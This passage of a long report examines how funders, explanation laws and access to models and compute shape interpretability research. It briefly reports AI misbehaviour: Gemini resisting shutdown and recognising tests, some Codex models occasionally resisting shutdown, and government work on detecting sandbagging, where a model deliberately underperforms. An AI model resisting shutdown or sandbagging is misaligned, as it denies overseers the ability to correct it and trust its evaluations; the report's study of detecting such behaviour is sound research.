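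DARPA's management style wasn't the main obstacle, because an agency could keep the fixed phases, the shared problems and the independent evaluator and change only the test. It might give every team the same small networks, some with mechanisms planted by the evaluator, and score each explanation with one of the faithfulness tests that ambitious researchers now use on circuits. Teams would then compete to explain more of the network. They might still optimise for the score at the expense of understanding, but a user's approval would no longer count as evidence that an explanation was true.

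### Public funding after XAI

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million to a team led by David Bau at Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large open models without owning the hardware. Recipients of an infrastructure award have to build a working service and attract users. Those users can work on either circuits or probes, so the award's effect on the balance between them depends mainly on who signs up. It may help ambitious work slightly more, because companies have other reasons to pay for their own probes.

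The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended a new technology programme on interpretability, robustness and control (keeping an AI system within limits even if it is unsafe). DARPA would lead the programme, together with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The plan argued that AI is hard to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake, if nobody can explain or predict what it will do.

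That reasoning is close to DARPA's in 2016. But the Action Plan set no budget for the programme, and a recommendation funds no research until an agency issues a call or Congress provides money. The terms of such a call would matter more than whether it used the word "interpretability". If DARPA again tied the work to particular military users and annual demonstrations, it would probably get pragmatic research again. The plan also asked officials to make fundamental advances in interpretability a priority in the national strategy for AI research. That goal would suit the NSF's basic-research programmes better than another DARPA contract.

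The UK AI Security Institute does its own research and funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud-computing business and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors. The Institute invited ideas from fields such as complexity theory, economics and learning theory as well as interpretability, which makes the fund unusually open to mathematical research with no immediate use.

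The Institute's in-house research is more pragmatic. Its staff have tested whether probes and other methods can reveal *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A government that evaluates new models needs to know now whether these methods work, so the Institute has a practical reason to do this research itself and can leave questions that take longer to answer to the people it funds.

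Rules about who can apply can favour some kinds of research over others. The main collaborative calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, normally require at least three organisations from three different countries. These groups can include computer scientists, lawyers and hospitals, which suits research on explaining AI decisions to the public. A single laboratory with an unusual theory of neural networks would have to find partners before applying.

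The European Research Council (ERC), by contrast, offers established researchers up to €2.5 million over a maximum of five years, judges them on scientific excellence, and lets them propose any topic. Despite this freedom, one of the best-known interpretability projects it has supported, led by Fosca Giannotti in Pisa, belongs to explainable AI. Giannotti was already a leading researcher in that field, so the ERC didn't have to steer her towards it.

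### What philanthropies have asked for

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its requests to interpretability researchers have changed, as two of its calls for proposals show.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four areas, including interpretability, and offered grants of up to $1 million lasting up to two years. Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's work on circuits and then co-founded Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section. He asked for research that would build towards turning trained networks into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors could catch unexpected safety problems. This goal was ambitious, and a two-year grant would fund only a small step towards it.

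In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published a much larger call for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million within five months and listed 21 research areas, several of them in interpretability. Some of the interpretability areas were pragmatic, such as monitoring a model's activations and applying knowledge of its internals to practical problems. Others could suit ambitious researchers, such as studying toy models and designing networks that are easier to understand. Projects would typically last 6 to 24 months, and a first application needed about 300 words.

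The second call therefore covered more kinds of interpretability but gave none of them more time. A short application makes it easy to propose an odd idea, but a researcher with a ten-year plan would still have to divide it into projects of two years or less and show enough after each one to win funding for the next. Pressure to publish has a similar effect on students.

Open Philanthropy has also disclosed individual grants for interpretability, including about $2.6 million for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and about $560,000 for Bau's work on language models. The EleutherAI grant alone exceeds the 2026 dataset's total for interpretability, so the dataset's compiler probably missed the grant or filed it under another heading.

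In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Smaller funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, often support one person for a few months. Such a grant is too small to fund the work of explaining a neural network, but it lets a researcher try an idea before a larger funder would take it seriously.

The table compares the main programmes. The last column is a judgement about which kind of work the grant terms favour, not a count of funded projects.

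| Programme | Amount | Duration | What it asks for | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA XAI, 2016 | About $73 million for 2017–2020 | Four years | Software whose explanations help users | Strongly pragmatic |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $1 million per project | Up to two years | Steps towards reverse-engineering, in the interpretability section | Ambitious aim, short horizon |
| NSF, National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | $9 million | Several years | A shared research service | Either, depending on its users |
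| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million for all technical safety research | Typically 6–24 months | A project in one of 21 areas | Both, with more help for quick projects |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million at launch, up to £1 million per project | Varies by project | Alignment research, including theory | Either, unusually open to theory |
| ERC grants for established researchers | Up to €2.5 million each | Up to five years | The applicant's own research plan | Whatever the applicant prefers |

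More ambitious goals don't get longer funding. DARPA offered four years for practical tools, while Open Philanthropy offered two years for a step towards full understanding. Only the ERC offers a long grant and lets applicants choose the goal, but they must compete with researchers from every other science.

### Depending on a few funders

A few organisations appear repeatedly in this account. Bau's laboratory has received money from both the NSF and Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences funds its own projects and is also a partner in the UK fund. Two of the AI companies whose models the researchers might study are also partners in that fund.

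Depending on a few funders is financially risky. A group of four researchers at $250,000 each costs $1 million a year. If two funders pay half each and one withdraws, the group has to lose two people or find another funder, perhaps within months. Something similar happened across AI safety when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Ambitious projects are at greater risk because a ten-year effort to explain a model may be of little use to anyone else if it stops halfway, whereas a half-finished set of probes may already be useful.

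Funders may also make the same mistakes as each other. If two foundations ask the same adviser about a good but unusual proposal and both follow the advice, the second foundation adds nothing to the applicant's chances. Foundations are likely to share advisers often because the field has so few senior researchers. They could reduce the problem by using some reviewers from outside AI safety, such as neuroscientists or mathematicians, though these reviewers might be worse at judging whether a project matters for safety.

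Pooling money has a similar drawback, because a proposal that fails at the UK fund has in effect failed with several funders at once. In return, the partners can support larger projects together than each could alone, and applicants fill in only one form. AI companies also contribute to the fund, so a researcher who hopes to win a second grant may hesitate to embarrass one of them. A public rule that contributors can't choose projects or see results early would help.

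### Whether funders lead or follow

Funders often reply that they can only support what researchers propose, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Even DARPA, which had the strictest terms, let applicants choose among its three strategies or suggest "something completely different". Teams picked their own problems for the first phase, and DARPA planned to base the second phase's common problems partly on the selected teams' approaches.

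Philanthropies follow researchers' lead even more closely. Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for reverse-engineering work came from a researcher who had spent years doing it. Small philanthropic grants supported one of the first successes with sparse autoencoders, but the idea was the researchers' own, and no foundation had issued a large call for dictionaries of features.

A funder can still have a lot of influence by choosing among proposals. Suppose a foundation receives 100 applications, 30 of them ambitious, and funds 20. A proportional selection would include 6 ambitious projects. If the foundation funds only 2, it moves the field towards pragmatic work without asking anyone to change their plans.

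Those figures would leave out people who read the call and decided not to apply. If another 30 ambitious researchers had stayed away because the grants were too short, 60 of all 130 plans (46%) would be ambitious, compared with only 30% of the applications the foundation received. The foundation could still truthfully say that it had followed its applicants. Researchers may also rewrite an ambitious plan to sound pragmatic, or the reverse, so funders can't rely on how applicants describe their work.

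Foundations and agencies could use their own records to settle much of the question of whether grant terms limit what researchers propose. They could publish how many applications of each kind they received and funded, without naming applicants, and compare calls for proposals that differ mainly in grant length. If a five-year call attracted many more ambitious proposals than a two-year call from the same funder, the shorter term was discouraging researchers from proposing ambitious work.

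The evidence so far suggests that funders leave the choice of methods largely to researchers but shape how the results are judged. DARPA's teams tried very different techniques, from causal models to networks that wrote captions, but all of them had to show that their explanations helped a user. A foundation that wants more ambitious work should therefore put less effort into describing promising methods, which researchers know better than it does, and more into deciding what it would accept as progress two years into a problem that may take ten.

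## What explanation laws demand

A legal duty to explain AI decisions could create far more demand for interpretability than any funder could, because every bank and employer it covers must comply, while grant terms affect only the researchers who apply. Whether that demand reaches people who study the inside of neural networks depends on what the law requires these organizations to explain.

### Four duties

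The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company that makes such decisions must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects their data, and again if they ask. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

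The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and showed her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

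The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirms that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

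A lender can't necessarily avoid these duties by buying a score from somebody else. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include systems for assessing people's credit. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

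Article 86 also covers final decisions that a loan officer makes after reading a model's recommendation, which the GDPR may not. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right does. An essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86's practical effect may be limited for the same reason.

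In the United States, lenders have to explain refusals whether or not they use AI. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, requires a lender that refuses a consumer to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*).

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
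| GDPR | The company making an automated decision, to the person | The procedure and principles it applied | When it collects the data, and on request |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the deployer | How to interpret and use the output | When it supplies the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the person affected | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | On request |
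| Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application, or of a request for reasons |

### What the EU has postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses subject to the 2027 date. The think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the old dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The EU said compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late.

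Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, which contains Article 13 but not Article 86.

But another amended provision may leave Article 86 with little effect. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit system now in use, at least until December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. A court might prefer a reading that gives Article 86 some effect sooner.

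The GDPR's duties still apply. The European Commission has proposed changes, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that these were still under negotiation. Regulation B also remains in force, so someone refused credit in the EU or the US can already ask for reasons.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender requires a score of 65. An applicant with no problems scores 70, but one who has missed a payment and recently moved house scores 50. Two quite different models could produce these scores. One subtracts 10 points for each problem, while the other subtracts 20 points only if the applicant has both.

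A feature-attribution method such as SHAP divides the lost 20 points between the two problems by adding them one at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the effect of each. In the model that penalises only the combination, the first problem added has no effect and the second takes off 20 points. The method therefore assigns 10 points to each problem, as it does in the model with separate penalties.

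| | Separate penalties | Penalty for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 50 | 50 |
| Points attributed to the missed payment | −10 | −10 |
| Points attributed to the recent move | −10 | −10 |
| Score without the missed payment | 60, still refused | 70, approved |

An American lender could send the same notice in both cases. It would state the refusal, the lender's name and address, the applicant's protection against discrimination and the responsible federal agency. It would also give two reasons, "missed payment" and "length of residence". The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender used a credit score, a separate law requires it to disclose the score and the key factors behind it, but the lender must still give the reasons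 for refusal.

The approach suggested by the CJEU would tell this applicant more. They would learn whether a clean payment record alone would have got them the loan, which it would have if the model penalised the combination, but not if it applied separate penalties. The lender can find this out by changing the data and rerunning the model, without looking inside it.

If the model is a neural network, a circuit-level account would add the steps between the data and the score. Researchers might find, for example, that the network combines an applicant's address history and first name into an internal feature that tracks national origin, and that this feature lowers the score. American law forbids lenders from discriminating on that basis, but a notice that listed only "length of residence" would not reveal this. A lender could also detect the discrimination by comparing refusal rates among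 otherwise similar applicants, but the circuit would show where it came from, which should help engineers remove it. Many credit models, though, are simple enough to read directly and have no hidden circuit to find.

### Lawful explanations and faithful ones

The CFPB's official comments still require a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it scored, and forbid leaving out any principal reason. A circular from the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from a sample checklist when those reasons didn't fit. The accuracy requirement already rules that out.

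An explanation can still meet these standards without being faithful to the model in the sense ambitious researchers mean, partly because the law requires much less detail. In the loan example, "missed payment" and "length of residence" are accurate reasons for both models, but they don't reveal which one the lender used. Researchers testing a circuit for faithfulness would expect the explanations of the two models to differ.

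Lenders also have some choice about how to select the reasons. The CFPB lets them compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can give different reasons for the same model calculation. Suppose an applicant gets 8 points for income and 12 for payment history. If people who just passed average 10 and 20, the applicant falls further short on payment history (8 points) than on income (2 points). If all applicants average 22 and 21, the applicant falls further short on income (14 points) than on payment history (9 points).

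Applicants may also have no way to check what they are told. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. CK could have used these to test whether the explanation was true. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's proposal. It required an explanation of why the two results differed, and left regulators and courts to examine anything the company claimed was secret. A false explanation is illegal, but it may go unnoticed unless someone with access to the model investigates.

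The full understanding of a network that Gao hopes for wouldn't satisfy the law by itself either. By the court's reasoning, a lender that had it would still have to write the applicant a short summary. DARPA's programme similarly judged explanations by whether they helped users.

BEUC, which campaigns for stronger rights to an explanation, wants lenders to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. It thinks an explanation should help people recognise a breach of the law, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. A lender could provide most of this from its records of how it built and supervised the system, and even BEUC doesn't ask for an account of the circuits inside the model.

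### Rules for frontier models

Laws on frontier models are meant to help regulators and the public judge whether a company is controlling serious risks, rather than to explain a refusal to the person affected. This aim is closer to what AI safety researchers want from interpretability, but the laws largely let companies choose their methods.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. A company can meet all these duties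 with behavioural tests and ordinary safeguards, without producing evidence from a model's internals.

Audit laws don't necessarily require anyone to understand how a model works. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, in which the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor can do this using the tool's results, without access to the model's weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of whether large developers were meeting their safety duties, but not of whether anyone understood their models.

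The EU's July 2026 changes come closer to an inspection of internals. White & Case explains that they extend the AI Office's supervision to some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and to systems within very large online platforms. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Office can order operators to provide access to these systems and explain them. It can also appoint outside experts and impose daily penalties on companies that resist, of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. An inspector might use these powers to ask what a company's probes had found, but they don't oblige the company to have developed any.

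### Disclosure or a firmer duty

Amodei favours "light-touch" rules that would require companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing, but not require them to use it. He expects companies to learn from one another's disclosures. Anthropic suggested such transparency rules to California's task force on frontier models, and Amodei thinks other governments could adopt them.

SB 53 later required transparency, but it doesn't single out interpretability. A company that tests only its models' behaviour can describe those tests without mentioning interpretability. Amodei's version would at least require the company to disclose that it doesn't use interpretability in its testing.

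His objection to mandatory scans is persuasive. If a law passed in early 2024 had required companies to examine each model with SAEs, they might still be paying for that work after simpler probes had outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful requests. Companies would also have a reason to run the cheapest scan the law allowed.

The case for a stricter duty is that a disclosure can reveal almost nothing. "We used interpretability in our safety assessment" could describe a thorough investigation or a few hours with one probe. A regulator could instead require results without naming a method. For example, outside testers could plant flaws in 20 copies of a model, leave another 20 unchanged, and publish how many flaws the company found and how many false alarms it raised. The company could use any method, so the duty would favour interpretability only if it worked.

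This would also answer Amodei's complaint that nobody knows what to put in the law. But a company might find planted flaws and still miss one that arose naturally. Regulators would have to keep changing the test, or companies would learn to find only the kinds of flaw it contained.

### How far the law steers research

The law's influence is clearest in research on explaining individual decisions, where it encouraged work that deliberately avoided a model's internals. In their 2017 paper "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have to change for them to get a different result, and discussed the GDPR in detail. In 2025, the CJEU described much the same kind of explanation.

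The law has also inspired research on what a good explanation is. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report that Austria's social ministry hosts on its website, examines the theoretical basis of Article 86. The project starts from a legal duty, but its subject is how people understand decisions made by AI.

Lenders need reasons for their decisions, but they can often get them by choosing a simpler model, which creates no demand for research on complicated ones. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO helped organise a competition to explain predictions about home-equity loans, and a team from Duke University won an award for a model that people could read directly. Amodei's mortgage example matters for interpretability only if a large neural network would improve on simpler models enough to justify the effort of explaining it.

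Legal influence is harder to find among grant-makers. DARPA planned its explainable AI programme for military users before the EU adopted the GDPR. The philanthropic calls that funded reverse-engineering were about safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI also gave safety as the main reason for their work on features and circuits. A paper that mentions the GDPR in its introduction is weak evidence of legal influence, because its authors may have chosen the topic first and looked for a reason afterwards.

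The law therefore appears to create a steady demand for explanation tools and very little for understanding how networks compute. The demand for explanation tools can be tested because the EU postponed the duties in Article 13 by at least a year but left those in the GDPR in place. If companies cut their spending on tools for Article 13 but not on tools for answering GDPR requests, the Article 13 deadline was driving the work on those tools.

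The duties that take effect in August 2028 may eventually matter more to ambitious researchers, because they cover AI in products such as medical devices, where a rare mistake can kill someone. A regulator who wanted evidence about failures that tests had not revealed would have a reason to ask how the model works. But the technical standards are unfinished, and if they allow extensive testing and human supervision instead, manufacturers will probably choose those.

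## Access to models and compute, and who should do which work

Companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret, and without the weights, outside researchers can't read activations, train probes or trace circuits. Few people outside a company could therefore help to answer a regulator who demanded to know how its model worked. The work a group should do depends partly on what it can access.

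### What each kind of group has

| Group | What it has | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Unreleased models, training data, records of reinforcement learning, plenty of compute | Independence, and time free of product releases |
| Universities | Students, experts in many subjects, no release dates | Frontier models, engineers, compute |
| Non-profits | Independence from the labs' sales, freedom to change goals | Frontier models, compute, secure funding |

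When a lab trains a model with reinforcement learning, it can save what the model writes along the way, and these transcripts are hard to replace. Google DeepMind's interpretability team searched the transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found that the model sometimes recognised tests and had outbursts of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Outsiders can test the finished model, but they can't look back at how it behaved during training.

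Early access to models also changes how a team can work. Google DeepMind partly credits early access for the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which also sees new models' training transcripts. So much of this material is unexplored that the team has a good chance of finding something interesting without a plan, and it can worry less about deadlines. A university group that explores a two-year-old open model in the same way will probably rediscover more of what others already know.

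The labs, too, are outsiders to each other's models. Google DeepMind had stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown by telling it that shutdown took priority. Another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even when told this. Google DeepMind could only guess why, because it has no access to those models' internals.

Universities can offer expertise that a lab may not have, such as neuroscience. Amodei hopes to attract neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain.

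### Why the better team shouldn't do everything

A lab might be better than a university at both kinds of interpretability work, but the field can still gain if each concentrates on one. Suppose each has one team, which could produce the following numbers of useful results in a year if it did only one kind of work. The numbers are invented.

| | Pragmatic results | Ambitious results |
|---|---|---|
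| Lab | 12 | 4 |
| University | 2 | 2 |

The lab gives up three pragmatic results for every ambitious one it produces, while the university gives up only one, so the university has a *comparative advantage* in ambitious work.

If both teams divide their time equally between pragmatic and ambitious work, they produce 7 pragmatic and 3 ambitious results between them. If the university does only ambitious work and the lab spends three-quarters of its time on pragmatic work, they produce 9 pragmatic and 3 ambitious results with no extra work.

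Whether universities should do the ambitious work depends on how much a lack of access hurts each kind of research, and the proposals for dividing the work disagree about this. If the university in this example could produce 8 pragmatic results instead of 2, it would give up four pragmatic results for each ambitious one. The university should then concentrate on pragmatic work, even though the lab would still be better at both.

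### If the lab won't publish

The extra results help the rest of the field only if the lab shares them. The next table uses the original numbers and includes only results the public can read.

| Share of its results the lab publishes | Both divide their time equally | Both specialise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 pragmatic, 3 ambitious | 9 pragmatic, 3 ambitious |
| One-third | 3 pragmatic, 1.7 ambitious | 3 pragmatic, 2.3 ambitious |
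| None | 1 pragmatic, 1 ambitious | 0 pragmatic, 2 ambitious |

If the lab publishes less than a third of its results, specialising leaves the public with fewer pragmatic results than before. The lab may still use its unpublished results to make its own models safer, but a competitor with the same problem would have to repeat the work.

Outside researchers need to be able to check the claims a lab publishes. Suppose the lab publishes all nine of its pragmatic results and three are wrong. A regulator who can't tell which three has a one-in-three chance of relying on a mistake whenever they use one of the results. If the university spent half its year testing them, the field might lose one ambitious result but learn which six to trust. That would often be worthwhile, but the university team would need access to the lab's model and would need to have kept up its pragmatic skills.

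University teams could run the tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because Google had released models and SAEs to run them on. But outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its weights. They can train an open model to recognise tests and steer that instead, as Tim Hua and his colleagues did. This is a useful test of the method, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found in its own model.

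### What access costs

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs limits research outside industry. The difficulty comes from training many of them. Once the activations were saved, training one of their larger SAEs on 8 billion tokens would take about a day, since they could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips.

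Gemma Scope provides sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for three places in every layer of two models, and for some layers of a third. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3. Goodfire studied a much larger model, but only one of its layers.

| Project | Largest model | Published scale |
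|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | 27 billion weights | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | 27 billion weights | Over 1 trillion trained weights, about 110 petabytes of stored data |
| Goodfire, February 2026 | 1 trillion weights | 80 processors for six hours, about 33 terabytes of saved activations |

The first release used about 15% of the computing it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and its saved activations took up about as much storage as a million copies of English Wikipedia (Google DeepMind, 2024). The successor needed about five times as much storage (Google DeepMind, 2025).

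Despite these large quantities, a university may be able to afford the computing. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and a fifth of that is 6 × 10²². A modern graphics processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 42,000 hours, which would cost around $83,000 at $2 an hour. A large research grant could cover that, though this rough estimate leaves out storage, failed experiments and salaries.

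The engineering is harder to buy. Training one sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte of saved activations from disk every second, so Lieberum and colleagues built a system that let several training jobs share the same data.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes similar work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The company wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. It started with an open-source program that runs large models efficiently by mixing text from many requests and splitting long documents into pieces. Goodfire's engineers had to copy the activations out without slowing the model down, then match each one to its token.

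Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten groups finished in six hours. The run used 480 processor-hours, which cost about $960 at $2 an hour. A simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware and cost up to $27,000. Goodfire doesn't report how long the engineering took. If two engineers earning $250,000 a year each spent three months on it, their salaries would have come to $125,000, about 130 times the cost of the final run.

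For projects like this, a grant for computing time won't be enough. A university would also need engineers, whom companies can pay more, or working software that someone else has built.

Ambitious work can take a lot of computing, even for groups with good engineers. A circuit may run through many layers, so researchers want tools that cover several layers at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of weights in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers. A tool for 40 layers therefore needs about 16 times as many weights as one for 10. The team reduced the computing needed but trained tools that cover all layers at once only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

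### Open models and shared services

Outsiders with enough hardware can do almost anything with the internals of an open-weight model. Goodfire trained an SAE on Kimi's activations and could steer the model while it reasoned. It had earlier released two SAEs for DeepSeek's R1. That model has 671 billion weights, and Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls running it at scale an engineering challenge. Developers usually release open weights without the training data or the reinforcement-learning transcripts, so researchers can study what a model computes more easily than how it learned to do so.

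Released tools reduce the cost further, because one group pays for the training and everyone else reuses the result. McDougall and colleagues list questions they hope others will use Gemma Scope 2 to answer, including how further training changes a model's internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) already uses the new tools to study this.

A lab that releases tools also influences what outsiders study. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in circuits and real model failures than in new SAE designs, and anyone studying a different family of models has to pay for their own dictionaries. Even with free tools, tracing circuits in the larger models takes a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using dictionaries with about 16,000 entries instead of 262,000 for this work, which saves money but makes the analysis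 less detailed.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the publicly funded service that David Bau's group leads, solves a different problem by letting researchers share the model itself. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

1. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, saying which activations to read or change.
2. The software turns the experiment into a small file and sends it to NDIF.
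3. NDIF runs the experiment on a model that it already has loaded, alongside other people's experiments.
4. The researcher gets back only the results they asked to save.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, which made the model reverse the meaning of its output, such as producing "lie" instead of "truth".

Sharing one copy of a large model saves a lot of hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models NDIF hosts, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory for its weights at two bytes each. That takes at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes each, so ten researchers with their own copies would need at least 110. Running one shared copy continuously on 11 processors would cost about $193,000 a year at $2 per processor-hour. NDIF's *The Fabric* advertises free access, so a student with a laptop can experiment on a model that their university couldn't afford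 to host.

Many shared AI services are built for scientists who want to use a model rather than study it. In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory launched one that gives US Energy Department researchers access to language models and scientific models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Such a service would be useful for mechanistic interpretability only if it let researchers read and change a model's activations as well as see its answers.

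A company could use the same approach to let outsiders experiment on a closed model without giving them its weights. It would have to limit what they could export, since enough activations might help a competitor copy the model or an attacker defeat its safeguards. Independent researchers could still repeat an experiment, such as the steering of Sonnet 4.5, on the original model.

### Three ways to divide the work

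Amodei thinks much of interpretability suits academics without large computing resources. This is true of work on mathematical theory, small models and dictionaries that others have trained, but less true of tracing circuits through a large model, because the compute required grows quickly with the number of layers.

Google DeepMind says that its access to frontier models, training data and compute gives it significant advantages, and that it chooses projects with these in mind. But it believes its pragmatic approach also applies outside AI companies. It thinks simple methods may help outside researchers even more than they help the labs, because these methods tend to need less compute and infrastructure.

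One project it supervised through the training programme MATS supports this. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a language model with a version that had further training in reasoning. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its earlier steps. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could also do this fairly well. They then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered this backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers learned something new about a recent kind of model by comparing the finished versions, without searching a lab's training transcripts.

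Google DeepMind's main example, steering Sonnet 4.5, shows the limits of the argument, because the steering vector was simple to make only for someone who had the model. Black-box methods can also require access. Reading a model's reasoning is easy if the company shows it, but OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users. A complicated method can also become simple once the tools exist. Google DeepMind says that circuit tracing should be a standard technique for anyone who already has trained cross-layer tools and can easily trace circuits with them.

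The third option is to leave long-term theory to universities, because they don't have to release products. Bau's defence of curiosity fits this view. But universities have deadlines too, since students need publications and many grants last only two years. Some ambitious work also needs an industry lab's resources. Gao's team trains sparse models that are extremely expensive for their size, and few universities could take over that research if OpenAI stopped. Theorists with no colleagues working on large models might also be slow to notice which findings don't hold for those models.

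A better rule would divide projects by the access they need instead of by how ambitious they are. Labs would prioritize work on unreleased models and training transcripts, which only they can do. Outsiders would do more of the work that open models allow, such as testing a probe or explaining a small network completely. Independent groups would also repeat some of the labs' experiments, even when a lab could do so faster. Labs and outsiders would each still do both ambitious and less ambitious research, and the portfolio model could help decide how much of each.

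### Small models by choice or necessity

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model used in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available for at least part of this period. The researchers suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason.

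The survey can't show how much access to models and compute influences researchers' choice of small models. Its data are from 2024 or earlier, and its papers came from a single review of the field. Researchers also have good scientific reasons to prefer small models, which they can retrain many times and have some hope of explaining in full.

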